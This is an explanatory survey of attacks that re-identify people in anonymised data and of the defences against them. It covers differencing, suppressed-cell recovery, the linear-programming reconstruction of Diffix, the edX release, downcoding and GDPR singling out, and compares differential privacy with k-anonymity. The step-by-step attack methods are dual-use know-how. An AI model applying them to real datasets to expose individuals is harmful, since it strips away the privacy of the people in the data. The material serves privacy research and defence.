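The attack does better on IPUMS because two lists are less likely to overlap by chance when there are many possible values. Suppose the target's group in each release lists the target's occupation and nine others. With 14 possible occupations, the two lists must share at least five of the others. With 247 equally common occupations, there is a 71% chance that they share none. Real occupations are not equally common, and Ganta and colleagues found that an even spread of values matters more than the number of values. The attack ruled out more candidates when the sensitive attribute was industry, which has only 145 categories, than when it was occupation.

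Increasing k reduced the number of people exposed, because larger groups have more values in common. A third and fourth release helped the attacker considerably when k was small, but hardly at all when k was large. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness also reduced the exposure but did not prevent it, since two varied lists can still have a single value in common, as Omar's do. Their drawback was much larger groups. On IPUMS with k = 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 with ℓ = 5, and to about 1,300 with t = 0.4.

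These experiments favour the attacker in some ways. They assume the attacker knows who is in both samples and always finds the right group. Each person also has the same occupation in both samples, whereas two hospitals may treat the same patient for different illnesses. If Omar had gone to the first hospital with flu and to the second with a fracture, the attacker would have wrongly concluded that he has diabetes. Ganta and colleagues do not say their results show a flaw in the methods, since nobody had designed the methods for independent releases. But a hospital cannot stop other organisations from publishing data about its patients.

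### Subtracting one total from another

A data holder can publish totals instead of records and withhold any total that covers too few people. Suppose a company publishes monthly salary totals only for groups of at least ten. In March, the 20 people in one office earn £70,000 between them. In April, after Priya has joined and nothing else has changed, the total for 21 people is £74,200. Both groups meet the minimum size, but subtracting the first total from the second shows that Priya earns £4,200 a month. This attack is called differencing.

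Differencing also works on averages. If a cluster of ten patients has a mean age of 44, and an eleventh patient raises it to 45, the new patient's age is 11 × 45 − 10 × 44 = 55. A data holder who updates clusters as people come and go therefore has to consider what someone could learn by comparing versions.

Refusing to publish any total that differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people would not be enough to protect the company's employees. Suppose it has ten employees in Leeds, ten in York and one who works from home. The totals for Leeds, York and the whole company each cover at least ten people, and any two of them differ by at least ten. Subtracting both office totals from the company total leaves the home worker's salary. To be safe, the company has to check whether any combination of the totals it has ever published isolates someone.

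### Recovering a suppressed cell

Statistical tables invite such subtractions because they usually include row and column totals. In this invented example, a health office withholds any count from 1 to 4:

| District | Asthma | Diabetes | Cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 12 | withheld | 34 |
| South | 15 | 9 | 11 | 35 |
| East | 8 | 14 | 10 | 32 |
| Total | 43 | 35 | 23 | 101 |

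The missing number is 34 − 20 − 12 = 2. To prevent this calculation, statistical offices use secondary suppression, withholding other cells so that no row or column has only one gap. Here the office could also withhold the diabetes count for North and both the diabetes and cancer counts for South. The number of cancer patients in North could then be anything from 0 to 13. The totals would stay the same because each additional cancer patient in North would mean one fewer patient with diabetes in North, one fewer with cancer in South and one more with diabetes in South.

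Readers who know the office's rule can narrow this range. If the office always prints zeros, every withheld count is at least 1. At least one of the four must also be below 5, because otherwise the office would have had no reason to withhold any of them. That leaves only 1 to 4 and 9 to 12. The range also depends on which cells the office chooses to withhold. If the other withheld counts in that row and column had been 3 and 4 instead of 12 and 11, the missing number could have been no higher than 5.

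The office has given up three accurate counts to protect one. It must also check every other table it makes from the same data, because a separate list of cancer patients by district would reveal the protected count.

### Reconstruction from noisy answers

Adding a random error to each count prevents exact subtraction, but an attacker who can ask enough questions can average the errors out. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker can work out almost everyone's value if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which for 10,000 people means well below 100.

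In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) used this idea to attack Diffix, a commercial system that answers questions about a confidential database. Diffix allowed unlimited questions, withheld low counts and added more noise for each condition in a question. Its maker, Aircloak, had invited researchers to attack it and offered prizes of up to $5,000.

One of the test databases held 827 real loans from a Czech bank. Cohen and Nissim assumed that the attacker knows the clients' ID numbers and wants to find out which loans have status C. They proceeded as follows:

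1. Choose thousands of random-looking sets of clients. Describing a random set normally takes many conditions, which would add a lot of noise, so they used a formula instead. It multiplies the client's number by a prime, raises the result to a power and includes the client if a certain digit is, for example, even.
2. Ask Diffix how many clients in each set have status C.
3. Give each client an unknown value between 0 and 1, and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the values whose totals best fit all the answers.
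4. Round each value to 0 or 1.

The attack used 3,500 questions about a range of ID numbers with 73 clients. Although the noise had a standard deviation of 4, the attack correctly determined whether each client's loan had status C. It also made no mistakes on three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 clients.

The attack succeeds because each client is in about a third of the sets. Over 3,500 answers, the noise shifts the difference between the average count for sets that include a given client and the average for sets that don't by only about 0.14, while a loan with status C raises a count by 1. The linear program separates this effect from those of the other clients. Withholding low counts does little to stop the attack, because the attacker can use large sets.

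The attacker may not need to know the ID numbers. In a simulation, Cohen and Nissim used the same method to find out which of 100 possible numbers belonged to clients. It found 11 of the 12 client numbers and made no false matches.

According to *When the signal is in the noise* (2018), Aircloak responded by restricting the functions that analysts could use in their questions. A later version, *Diffix Elm* (2022), does not let analysts specify which people a count includes. These changes make the attack harder by limiting what analysts can ask, so they also block some legitimate questions.

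### The edX dataset

An attacker can also combine groups within a single release. On 30 May 2014, Harvard and MIT published the records of 476,532 students who had registered for 16 online courses in edX's first year. Daries, Reich and colleagues, who worked on the release, report in *Privacy, Anonymity, and Big Data in the Social Sciences* (2014) that it was downloaded more than 650 times in the first month.

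FERPA, the US student privacy law, allows a university to publish student records without consent if it reasonably determines that students cannot be identified, "whether through single or multiple releases" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The team chose k = 5 with guidance from the universities' lawyers. Angiuli, Blitzstein and Waldo write in *How to De-Identify Your Data* (2015) that the aim was to make sharing legal, and that k = 5 does not guarantee that nobody can be re-identified.

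Each row described one student in one course. The team first made the data 5-anonymous on the combination of courses a student had taken, then on the combination of gender, birth year, country, course and number of forum posts. It included the number of posts because forum readers could count them. But all of a student's rows had the same random ID number, so anyone could link them. Suppose a student has the same details as four others in a statistics course and a different four in a history course. Linking her two rows singles her out, because she is the only person in both groups of five.

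The team had in effect protected 17 sets of attributes separately, one for each course and one for the combination of courses. When Cohen combined the sets, 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique and 73,136 (15.3%) were in groups of fewer than five. Even on the combination of courses alone, 245 students were unique. He suspects the team caused this by deleting rows in the second step without repeating the first check.

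The figure of 33,925 overstates the danger because many students had not given their gender or birth year, and a row with a blank could belong to someone with any value. If a blank matches every value, 9,125 students are still unique.

Cohen then considered an employer who wants to know whether an applicant has failed to complete a course. Applicants list the certificates they have earned but not the courses they gave up on. Of the 16,224 students with a certificate, about a third had a unique combination of certificates, gender, birth year, location and level of education. If blank entries count as matches, 732 students are still unique, and 333 of them had failed to complete at least one course.

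To test the attack, Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruitment service and searched by hand for 135 students. He chose students whose certificates made them unique, either alone or combined with one of gender, birth year and location. For three of them, he found a profile with exactly the same certificates and consistent personal details. All three had failed to complete a course.

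Cohen could not confirm the matches because his ethics board told him not to contact the students, but he estimates they are 90–95% likely to be correct. The main uncertainty is that he had to infer ages and locations from the profiles. The release also left out about a fifth of edX's students, any of whom could have been the real match, but he puts the chance of this at no more than about 1%. After he reported the first match, Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one, but they could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

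The LinkedIn matches relied mainly on certificates, which the team had not included in any quasi-identifier, so the matches are better evidence of a badly chosen quasi-identifier than of a failure of composition. The 33,925 unique students are clearer evidence about composition, because the team had identified every attribute involved as one that outsiders might know.

The protection also made the data less useful. About 5% of registrations in the original data had led to a certificate, but the share in the published data was a little over half that. The team had deleted many of the most active students' rows because these students often had unusual numbers of forum posts.

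### The record of attacks on anonymised data

Defenders of anonymisation often argue that attacks succeed only on badly anonymised data. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, found fourteen successful attacks, which re-identified 26% of records on average (95% confidence interval 5% to 48%). But in twelve of them, including those on the Massachusetts, AOL and Netflix data, the data holder had not followed any existing standard. Only one of the other two, the government test described earlier, involved health data, and its success rate was 0.013%.

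El Emam and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to judge de-identification either way. They also warn that a plausible number of unpublished studies could change the average substantially. In a *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four authors do paid consulting on de-identification.

*Global healthcare fairness* (2022) also found few public reports of people being re-identified from open health data. This is weak evidence of safety, because criminals have no reason to publish their attacks and embarrassed data holders may keep them quiet. El Emam and colleagues mention a story about a banker who used loan applications to find his borrowers in a cancer registry, and note that such an attack would be unlikely to appear in print. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (2020) acknowledges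 that commissioned tests are limited too, because hired testers have a fixed budget and, unlike criminals, cannot buy stolen data.

Cohen presents edX as a case in which experts followed the rules and the protection still failed. The team complied with the relevant law, used government guidance and documented its methods, and Harvard professors of computer science and statistics oversaw the work. He argues that the process nearly met the expert standard in US health privacy rules, except that the experts called the risk of re-identification "low" instead of "very small".

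El Emam's side could reply that edX did not hold health data, and that three unconfirmed matches are very few among 476,532 students, though Cohen searched for only 135 of them. They could also say that the team prepared the data badly. At the time, edX and LinkedIn were working together to let students display their certificates, and Cohen calls the decision to leave certificates out of the quasi-identifier "particularly indefensible". But if experts with legal advice can make this mistake, other data holders can hardly be sure that their own data are properly anonymised.

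A better reply is that holders should restrict access to data as well as anonymising them. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) reports that researchers have described no new attacks for settings where only approved analysts can use the data and the holder prevents them from linking in other data. El Emam and colleagues had already recommended contracts that forbid re-identification, and Daries and colleagues would rather regulate what researchers do with data than rely on anonymity. Cohen also favours several layers of protection, according to the University of Chicago's *Common deidentification methods don't fully protect data privacy, study finds*. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about data that anyone can download, since holders can't control what people combine them with.

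## What the choice of groups gives away, and singling out in data protection law

A single release can be enough for an attacker. Data holders try to blur their data as little as possible, so each blurred value suggests that something in the data made the blurring necessary. An attacker who knows which rule the holder followed can sometimes work out what that was.

### Minimality attacks

Wong and colleagues described this problem in 2007 and called the attacks that exploit it minimality attacks. Suppose a hospital requires every group to contain at least two patients, no more than half of whom have HIV. Its software merges age bands only when a band breaks this rule. The hospital publishes one group of seven patients aged 20–39, two of whom have HIV.

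An attacker who looks only at the group would give each patient a 29% chance of having HIV. But suppose the attacker also knows that two of the patients are in their twenties and five in their thirties. The software would have kept the two age bands apart unless one of them broke the rule. The older band cannot have broken it, because even two cases would be fewer than half of five. The younger band must therefore have broken it, which is possible only if both of its patients have HIV.

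Cohen notes that these attacks defeat ℓ-diversity by revealing sensitive values, but do not break k-anonymity. He lists two proposed defences. One is a stricter condition called m-confidentiality, and the other is to form groups using only the quasi-identifier. The second would work in the example, because merging bands by age alone reveals nothing about HIV.

### Downcoding

Cohen's own attack defeats both defences because its target is the quasi-identifier. He calls it downcoding, since it moves generalised values back down their hierarchy towards the originals. His simplest example has four people and two yes-or-no attributes, both in the quasi-identifier:

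| Old | Rich | Published: old | Published: rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | \* |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | \* |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published table is 2-anonymous and minimal, which means that making any of its values more precise would break k-anonymity. If both old people had been rich, or neither had been, the holder could have published that value. A star in two matching rows therefore means that one person has a 1 and the other a 0. The reader can use this to reconstruct all four records, two of which are unique.

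The reader still does not know which old person is rich. The trick also recovers less when a pair of rows has several hidden columns. Each column must contain one 0 and one 1, but the reader cannot tell which values belong to the same record. With ten hidden columns, 512 pairs of records are possible.

Cohen's main theorems concern data in which it is possible to work out which values belong together. In one of his examples, 100 people fall into ten clusters, and each person has many numerical measurements. Nine in ten people are typical, with every measurement close to the centre of their cluster. The others are scattered, and each of their measurements has an even chance of falling outside a narrow band around the centre. The hierarchy has one category for the narrow band, one for the rest of the cluster's range, and one that covers both. We can call these "normal", "abnormal" and "hidden".

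Suppose k = 10 and a cluster has exactly ten members, one of them scattered. The ten published rows must be identical, so a minimal algorithm hides a column only if the scattered person is abnormal in it. With five columns, the result could look like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, all ten rows | normal | hidden | hidden | normal | hidden |
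| Recovered, nine rows | normal | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| Recovered, one row | normal | abnormal | abnormal | normal | abnormal |

The attacker recognises such a group because about half its columns are hidden. If the group had no scattered member, no columns would be hidden, and if it had two, about three-quarters would be. In this small example, only about one cluster in twenty has exactly ten members and exactly one scattered member. With 40 columns, however, the chance that another scattered person in the cluster has the same pattern is about one in a trillion.

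The general result covers every minimal algorithm that is also hierarchical, meaning that it generalises values along a fixed hierarchy. For any k of 2 or more, Cohen proves that there are data and a hierarchy for which every such algorithm is vulnerable. The attacker refines a constant fraction of the records, in at least three-eighths of their columns, and the chance of failure becomes negligible as the table grows. The number of columns must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of records. In a second theorem, which is stronger but needs more artificial data, the attacker recovers every value of every record with any chosen probability below 1. With enough columns, this works even if k equals the number of records, so that the whole table is a single group.

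Downcoding uses only the generalised values, the published hierarchy, k and knowledge of how such data are usually distributed. Unlike most attacks on k-anonymity, it does not need a column that the data holder left out of the quasi-identifier, and it needs no auxiliary information about any individual. Putting every attribute in the quasi-identifier therefore does not stop it. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness do not stop it either, because both reduce to k-anonymity when no separate sensitive column remains.

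The theorems show that vulnerable data exist, but not that they are common. Cohen replies that an analyst with many columns might well look for clusters of about k rows and build the hierarchy around them, which would produce something like his example. He also argues that a single counterexample is enough to prove that k-anonymity protects people only under unstated assumptions about the data.

He left tests on real software to future work. He lists seven free packages, including ARX, μ-Argus and sdcMicro, and to his knowledge none of them guarantees minimal output. A program that coarsens whole columns usually blurs many values more than it has to, which makes the attacker's reasoning unreliable. Algorithms that work cell by cell preserve more detail and are therefore more exposed to the attack. Any table with the fewest possible stars is minimal, and Meyerson and Williams's approximation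 algorithm also stars a column only where the rows of a group differ.

### Predicate singling out

The recovered row in the example is so precise that it almost certainly fits only one person. This resembles what European law calls singling out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, mentions the term once, as an example of a way to identify a person, and does not define it. Cohen and Nissim (2020), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, propose a mathematical definition of one form of singling out.

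The attacker sees a release and produces a predicate, a description that each person either fits or does not. The predicate isolates someone if it fits exactly one record in the original data. Its weight is the probability that it fits a random person from the population the data came from.

Isolation alone is too easy to count as an attack. In a dataset of 365 random people, an attacker who has seen nothing can guess "born on 15 March", which has a weight of about 1/365. The chance that this fits exactly one person is 365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364, or 37%. In general, a predicate of weight w isolates one of n people with probability n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1). This probability is highest when w is 1/n, where it is about 1/e, or 37%, for large n.

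Blind guesses succeed much less often when the description is more specific. A description that fits one person in a million isolates somebody among 365 people only 0.04% of the time. If an attacker who has seen the release succeeds 10% of the time with such descriptions, the release must have helped. Cohen and Nissim therefore concentrate on predicates of negligible weight, whose weight shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n as the dataset grows. Such a predicate probably fits nobody else in the whole population, even outside the dataset. A method is secure against predicate singling out if its output never lets an attacker do significantly better than a blind guess of the same weight.

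Some k-anonymous releases fail this test. Suppose a program sorts people by income, groups them, and publishes each group's lowest and highest incomes as its range, for example £31,207.14 to £33,950.62. "Earns exactly £31,207.14" then probably fits one person in the table and very few outside it. In Cohen and Nissim's version of this attack, each record is a long random string, and the attack succeeds with probability 1. Mondrian's ranges, such as ages 25–26, also have real values as endpoints, but an age in years is too common to single anyone out by itself.

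Rounding the endpoints to fixed boundaries closes this leak but does not stop a more general attack. The attacker starts from the published description of a group of five people, which may be very specific if the table has many columns, and adds an arbitrary condition that each member has a one-in-five chance of meeting, such as a rule about the digits that the table hides. The combined description is at least as specific as the group's own, and it fits exactly one of the five with probability 5 × (1/5) × (4/5)^4, or 41%. For groups of ten and a one-in-ten condition, the probability is 39%, and it never drops below about 37% for larger groups.

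Cohen and Nissim prove that this attack succeeds with a probability of about η/e, where η is the probability that the algorithm's group descriptions have negligible weight. The proof assumes that the attacked group is limited in size and that records vary enough to make the hidden details unpredictable. Cohen and Nissim expect η to be high because good algorithms preserve as much detail as possible. But η would be zero for a table that contained only sex and ten-year age bands, because "woman aged 30–39" fits millions of people.

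An attacker who succeeds 37% of the time does not know which guesses were right, and the chance of isolating someone in each of ten large groups is about one in 20,000. Cohen therefore defines a compound attack, in which the attacker produces many predicates of negligible weight and all of them must isolate different people. His downcoding attacks provide such predicates, because matching a particular pattern of normal and abnormal results is a predicate of negligible weight. For the data in his first theorem, the attacker isolates a constant fraction of the people in the table with a negligible chance of failure. For the data in his second, the attacker isolates everyone, with any probability below 1 chosen in advance. These results apply only to minimal, hierarchical algorithms and specially structured data, whereas the 37% attack works on most kinds of detailed data.

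A method can pass the test and still be unsafe. Publishing a single exact count is secure against predicate singling out, but Cohen and Nissim show that a modest number of these counts, taken together, can isolate a person almost every time. They regard the test as a minimum that any general method of anonymisation must meet.

### The legal standard for anonymous data

The GDPR covers information about an identified or identifiable person and exempts anonymous data. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, assessed common techniques against the risks of singling out, linking records, and inference. It concluded that singling out is no longer a risk with k-anonymity,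 ℓ-diversity or t-closeness, and "may not" be one with differential privacy.

Cohen and Nissim reached the opposite conclusion from the Working Party about both k-anonymity and differential privacy, and they know of no mathematical analysis behind its verdict. They also argue that a technique which claims to anonymise any personal data must at least protect a random sample against an attacker who has no extra knowledge of it. The disagreement comes partly from which table is examined. In a published k-anonymous table with every column in the quasi-identifier, no row is unique, so no record appears singled out. Cohen and Nissim's predicates describe records in the original data, which an attacker can still reason about after the holder has blurred them. They accept that other mathematical readings of the legal text are possible.

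The Court of Justice of the European Union has since clarified, in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that the answer can depend on who holds the data. The case arose from the 2017 rescue of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed their comments, without their names, to the consultancy Deloitte, which its privacy notice did not mention. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform the shareholders and creditors.

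Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the Court's September 2025 ruling that such pseudonymised data are personal data for the recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and the SRB knew who they were at that point. By the same logic, a k-anonymous table could be anonymous for a researcher who receives it and still be personal data for the hospital that keeps the original.

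Lawmakers may change the definition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing parts of the ruling into the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities objected that the proposal went further than the Court had, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026).

### The 2026 draft guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, adopted a draft replacement for the 2014 opinion in July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. A tracker that recognised a browser by its sequence of FLoC cohorts and chose advertisements on that basis would therefore have identified the browser's user. This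 reading is contested. At an event on anonymisation, some participants asked the EDPB (2026) to reconsider the singling-out criterion for online identifiers, while others defended it.

The draft has three criteria, and data that meet all of them count as anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to one about the same person in another dataset.
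- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data.

The record isolation criterion amounts to 2-anonymity with every column in the quasi-identifier. The hospital's 3-anonymous table, introduced at the beginning, fails this criterion because only one row combines ages 20–29 with flu. The three rows in Carl's group are identical, so the group passes, but it fails the inference criterion because it reveals his diagnosis.

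Data that fail a criterion can still be anonymous. PPC Land describes the draft's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but the data can be anonymous if nothing connects the answers to an identifiable person. For Nora's group, the hospital would have to ask whether anyone could find out which of the three patients had flu.

To test an inference, the EDPB suggests comparing the release with one made from the same data without the person's record. If the inference works equally well on both, it comes from general knowledge about the population and does not count. Without Carl, the two other patients in their forties could not form a group of three. If the hospital then merged the five remaining patients, two of whom have cancer, into one group, the attacker's estimate for Carl would fall from certainty to 40%, so the original inference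 depends on his record. By contrast, an anonymised file of old loans can remain anonymous even if a bank uses it to predict that a new applicant will default. On this point the EDPB agrees with Clifton and Tassa rather than Cormode.

The EDPB expressly says that an attacker may use information about the anonymisation process. Minimality attacks and downcoding are therefore relevant to the inference criterion, but a data holder who checks only whether the published rows are unique will miss them. As digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* points out, the draft does not explain when to use k-anonymity or any of its alternatives.

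### Where the mathematical and legal tests differ

Cohen and Nissim's test applies to a method, which fails if one attacker with unlimited computing power can succeed on one distribution of data. The legal test applies to a particular dataset held by a particular party, and takes into account the cost, time and technology needed to identify someone. The chance of identification must be "insignificant" in reality but need not be zero, and the EDPB gives no number for this. A table vulnerable to downcoding could therefore be legally anonymous in a secure research centre whose staff have no realistic way of connecting the recovered rows to people.

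In other respects the law is stricter. Cohen and Nissim's attacker knows nothing about individuals beyond the release, while the legal test covers any auxiliary information that someone could reasonably obtain, including by hiring a third party. For example, if someone could work out one engineer's pay by subtracting a figure in a company's internal report from a published salary total, the EDPB considers the inference criterion violated for anyone who can obtain that report. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people. It does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification as equivalent to a legal ban, which limits how far data holders can rely on the contracts that El Emam and colleagues recommend. It expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of attacks, so data that are anonymous today may become personal data later.

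The two tests also treat uncertain guesses differently. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salary of every employee in a large organisation but gets only one right, and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a successful inference. The basic attack on k-anonymity would probably not count either, because it isolates a person 37% of the time and the attacker cannot tell when it has worked. Cohen's compound attack avoids this problem because nearly all its descriptions are correct at once. But a description such as "abnormal in columns 2, 3 and 5" identifies a patient in the legal sense only if someone can use it to recognise that patient or treat them differently, for instance by matching it to test results in another file.

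## Differential privacy compared with minimum group sizes

The EDPB tests an inference by comparing a release with one made without the person's record. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, defines privacy by a similar comparison. An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any output.

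### The definition and an example

Let M be an algorithm that makes random choices, and let x and y be datasets that differ by one record. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero, a person's record can make an output at most e^ε times more or less likely, which is a factor of about 2.72 for ε = 1. A positive δ allows a small probability of exceeding this limit, but δ has to be far below 1/n for a dataset of n people. Otherwise a program could publish one complete record chosen at random, which satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

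Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the hospital adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The probability of an error of size z is proportional to e^(−εz), so changing the true count by 1 changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 and is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time.

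An attacker knows that 52 other patients have HIV and thinks there is a 50% chance that Tomas does too. The hospital publishes 53.4. This number is 2.72 times as likely if the true count is 53 as if it is 52, because the error is 0.4 instead of 1.4. The attacker's estimate for Tomas therefore rises to 2.72/3.72, or 73%. No other published number could raise it further. The limit depends on ε and on what the attacker believed before:

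| ε | Highest estimate, starting from 50% | Highest estimate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 14 | over 99.999% | 99.99% |

If the hospital instead publishes the exact count whenever it is at least 50, and the count is 53, an attacker who knows of the other 52 cases learns that Tomas has HIV. Withholding a count can be just as revealing. If there are 49 other cases and the attacker knows of them all, a published count of 50 reveals that Tomas has HIV, and a withheld count reveals that he doesn't. Few attackers know this much about a hospital's patients, but last month's count would be enough if Tomas were the only new patient.

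The exact rule does not satisfy the definition for any ε, because a result that is certain with Tomas's record can be impossible without it. Dwork and Roth show that every algorithm without randomness has this problem unless its output is the same for all data. If two datasets give different outputs, changing one record at a time turns the first into the second, and the output must change at some step. An attacker who knows every record except the one changed at that step can tell from the output which version of it is real.

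### Why earlier attacks fail

Differential privacy limits how much the attacker's odds can change, whatever those odds were beforehand and whatever information they were based on. The data holder therefore doesn't have to guess which columns an outsider knows, which was the weak point in the Massachusetts, Netflix and edX releases. Dwork and Roth note that under differential privacy, access to IMDb ratings would not help an attacker link a Netflix subscriber to the data any more than it would help link someone who was not in it.

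Minimality attacks and downcoding infer the original data from the output. Differential privacy limits these attacks because it is immune to post-processing. Any conclusion an attacker might compute corresponds to the set of outputs that lead to it, and differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of that set. This limit holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, as long as the random numbers stay secret.

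Differential privacy also composes. If the two hospitals that treated Omar each publish with ε = 1, the releases together satisfy ε = 2, even if neither hospital knew about the other. A data holder can set a total ε, called a privacy budget, and divide it among all the questions it answers. The alternative is to check every new answer against all the earlier ones, which Dwork and Roth say can be computationally infeasible, and refusing an answer can itself reveal something, as Tomas's case shows.

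A privacy budget does not make it safe to answer unlimited questions. Cohen and Nissim asked Diffix 3,500 questions about 73 bank clients. With a total ε of 1, each answer would need noise of scale 3,500 if the privacy losses were simply added together. Tighter accounting reduces this to about 300 if δ is one in a million, but the answers would still be useless.

As with k-anonymity, the data holder must protect people rather than rows. If the holder calculates the noise to hide a single row, a patient with three rows in a file of hospital visits has a weaker guarantee, 3ε instead of ε.

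### What it does not prevent

Differential privacy allows inferences from population patterns, such as those Cormode's classifier made from noisy counts. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study links smoking to cancer. Her premiums rise whether or not her data were in the study.

Clifton and Tassa give a case that looks more like a breach. If someone knows that a rich person earns $5 million more than the national average, an accurate noisy average reveals that person's income. They also note that records may not be independent. If Tomas infects four relatives with flu, removing his record still leaves four cases that suggest he had it. A group-based release would also allow both inferences.

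### Costs

The noise that differential privacy adds to a count does not depend on the count's size. A standard deviation of 1.4 is 0.014% of 10,000 cases but 47% of three cases, so counts for small communities lose the most accuracy. University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* says that differential privacy hides the contribution of small groups by design and calls the problem of including minorities "very hard". A minimum group size does not solve this problem either, since it usually requires withholding a count of three.

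Averages and totals need more noise when one person can have an extreme value. Clifton and Tassa cite a calculation for a US county whose true mean income was $16,708. With ε = 1, the published figure would be within $10,000 of the truth only 12% of the time. The holder can often avoid this by capping incomes. With a cap of $200,000 in a county of 10,000 people, changing one person's income moves the mean by at most $20, so noise of that scale is enough. The cap makes the average too low if some people earn more.

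The greatest loss under differential privacy is that researchers no longer get a record for each real person. To publish every patient's age with ε = 1, when ages can range from 0 to 100, a hospital must add noise with a scale of 100 years. Data holders can publish artificial records that reproduce chosen statistics, but researchers may miss patterns that those statistics don't capture. The noise also has no fixed limit, whereas a patient listed in the age band 20–29 is certainly in their twenties. Clifton and Tassa say that biomedical researchers need such certainty.

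### The case for keeping groups

Clifton and Tassa therefore think differential privacy suits a holder who keeps the data and answers known questions, while k-anonymity and its extensions suit one who publishes a table for any use. Many hospitals have neither the staff nor the interest to run analyses for outsiders.

Clifton and Tassa also think that group-based methods can be repaired. For data with many attributes, they suggest assuming that an attacker knows at most L of a person's values. The data holder then makes every combination of L values in the data occur at least K times, which requires much less blurring than protecting all the columns together. To prevent intersection attacks, they suggest that hospitals publish one joint table. These repairs depend on what attackers know and what other organisations publish, which the holder may not control.

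A sharper criticism is that companies use values of ε too high to give meaningful privacy. According to *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia, 2020), Apple reportedly used ε = 6 on Macs and 14 on iPhones to collect user data. McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, called values as high as 14 pointless. A phone can satisfy ε = 14 by answering a yes-or-no question falsely only once in 1.2 million times.

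Apple also reset its count of ε every day. If a Mac used its full allowance for 30 days, the total would be 180, which is too high to guarantee useful privacy. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues consider the daily reset a worse flaw than the large daily values. However, smaller values of ε can reduce accuracy. In one experiment they cite, an image classifier was 86% accurate without protection, 73% with ε = 8 and 67% with ε = 2.

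*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) notes that some applications of differential privacy have used ε above 50. It argues that the 1/k limit on the probability of re-identification is meaningful for every k above 1, whereas with a large ε the data holder must still test the data for leaks. Differential privacy also adds noise to common records that were never at risk.

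They are right that a large ε proves little by itself. But ε describes the worst case, and actual attacks may be much less successful. Goldsteen and colleagues' attack on the loan forest trained with ε = 10 did no better than guessing on average, though a different attack might succeed. The 1/k limit is also weaker than it seems, because it doesn't protect diagnoses and fails if the holder picks the wrong quasi-identifier or someone combines two releases. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez concede that no other model handles repeated releases better than differential privacy, so Apple's daily collection is a poor argument for returning to minimum group sizes.

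Probabilistic k-anonymity has been recommended as an answer to Cohen's downcoding attack. It requires that an attacker who knows the released data, the algorithm and any outside dataset can link a person to the right record with probability at most 1/k. For example, the data holder can cluster records into groups of k and randomly swap the quasi-identifier values within each group, which preserves the overall distribution of every column. The definition rules out reversible methods, but the data holder must still prove that a particular method isn't reversible. Swapping ages and postcodes is also not enough if the outside dataset includes diagnoses and only one patient has a certain illness.

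Choosing k is not easy either. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, points out that a principled choice would require knowing how k affects the risk of a privacy incident, which is hard to estimate. Clifton and Tassa argue that k at least has a clear meaning before anyone sees the data, while the confidence an attacker can gain at a given ε depends on the question and the data.

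Experiments suggest that the two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. Clifton and Tassa describe a 2013 comparison by Cormode and colleagues, who measured how precisely an attacker could infer sensitive values. Differential privacy often gave the best protection for a given level of usefulness, but ℓ-diversity could be preferable when researchers needed more accurate answers.

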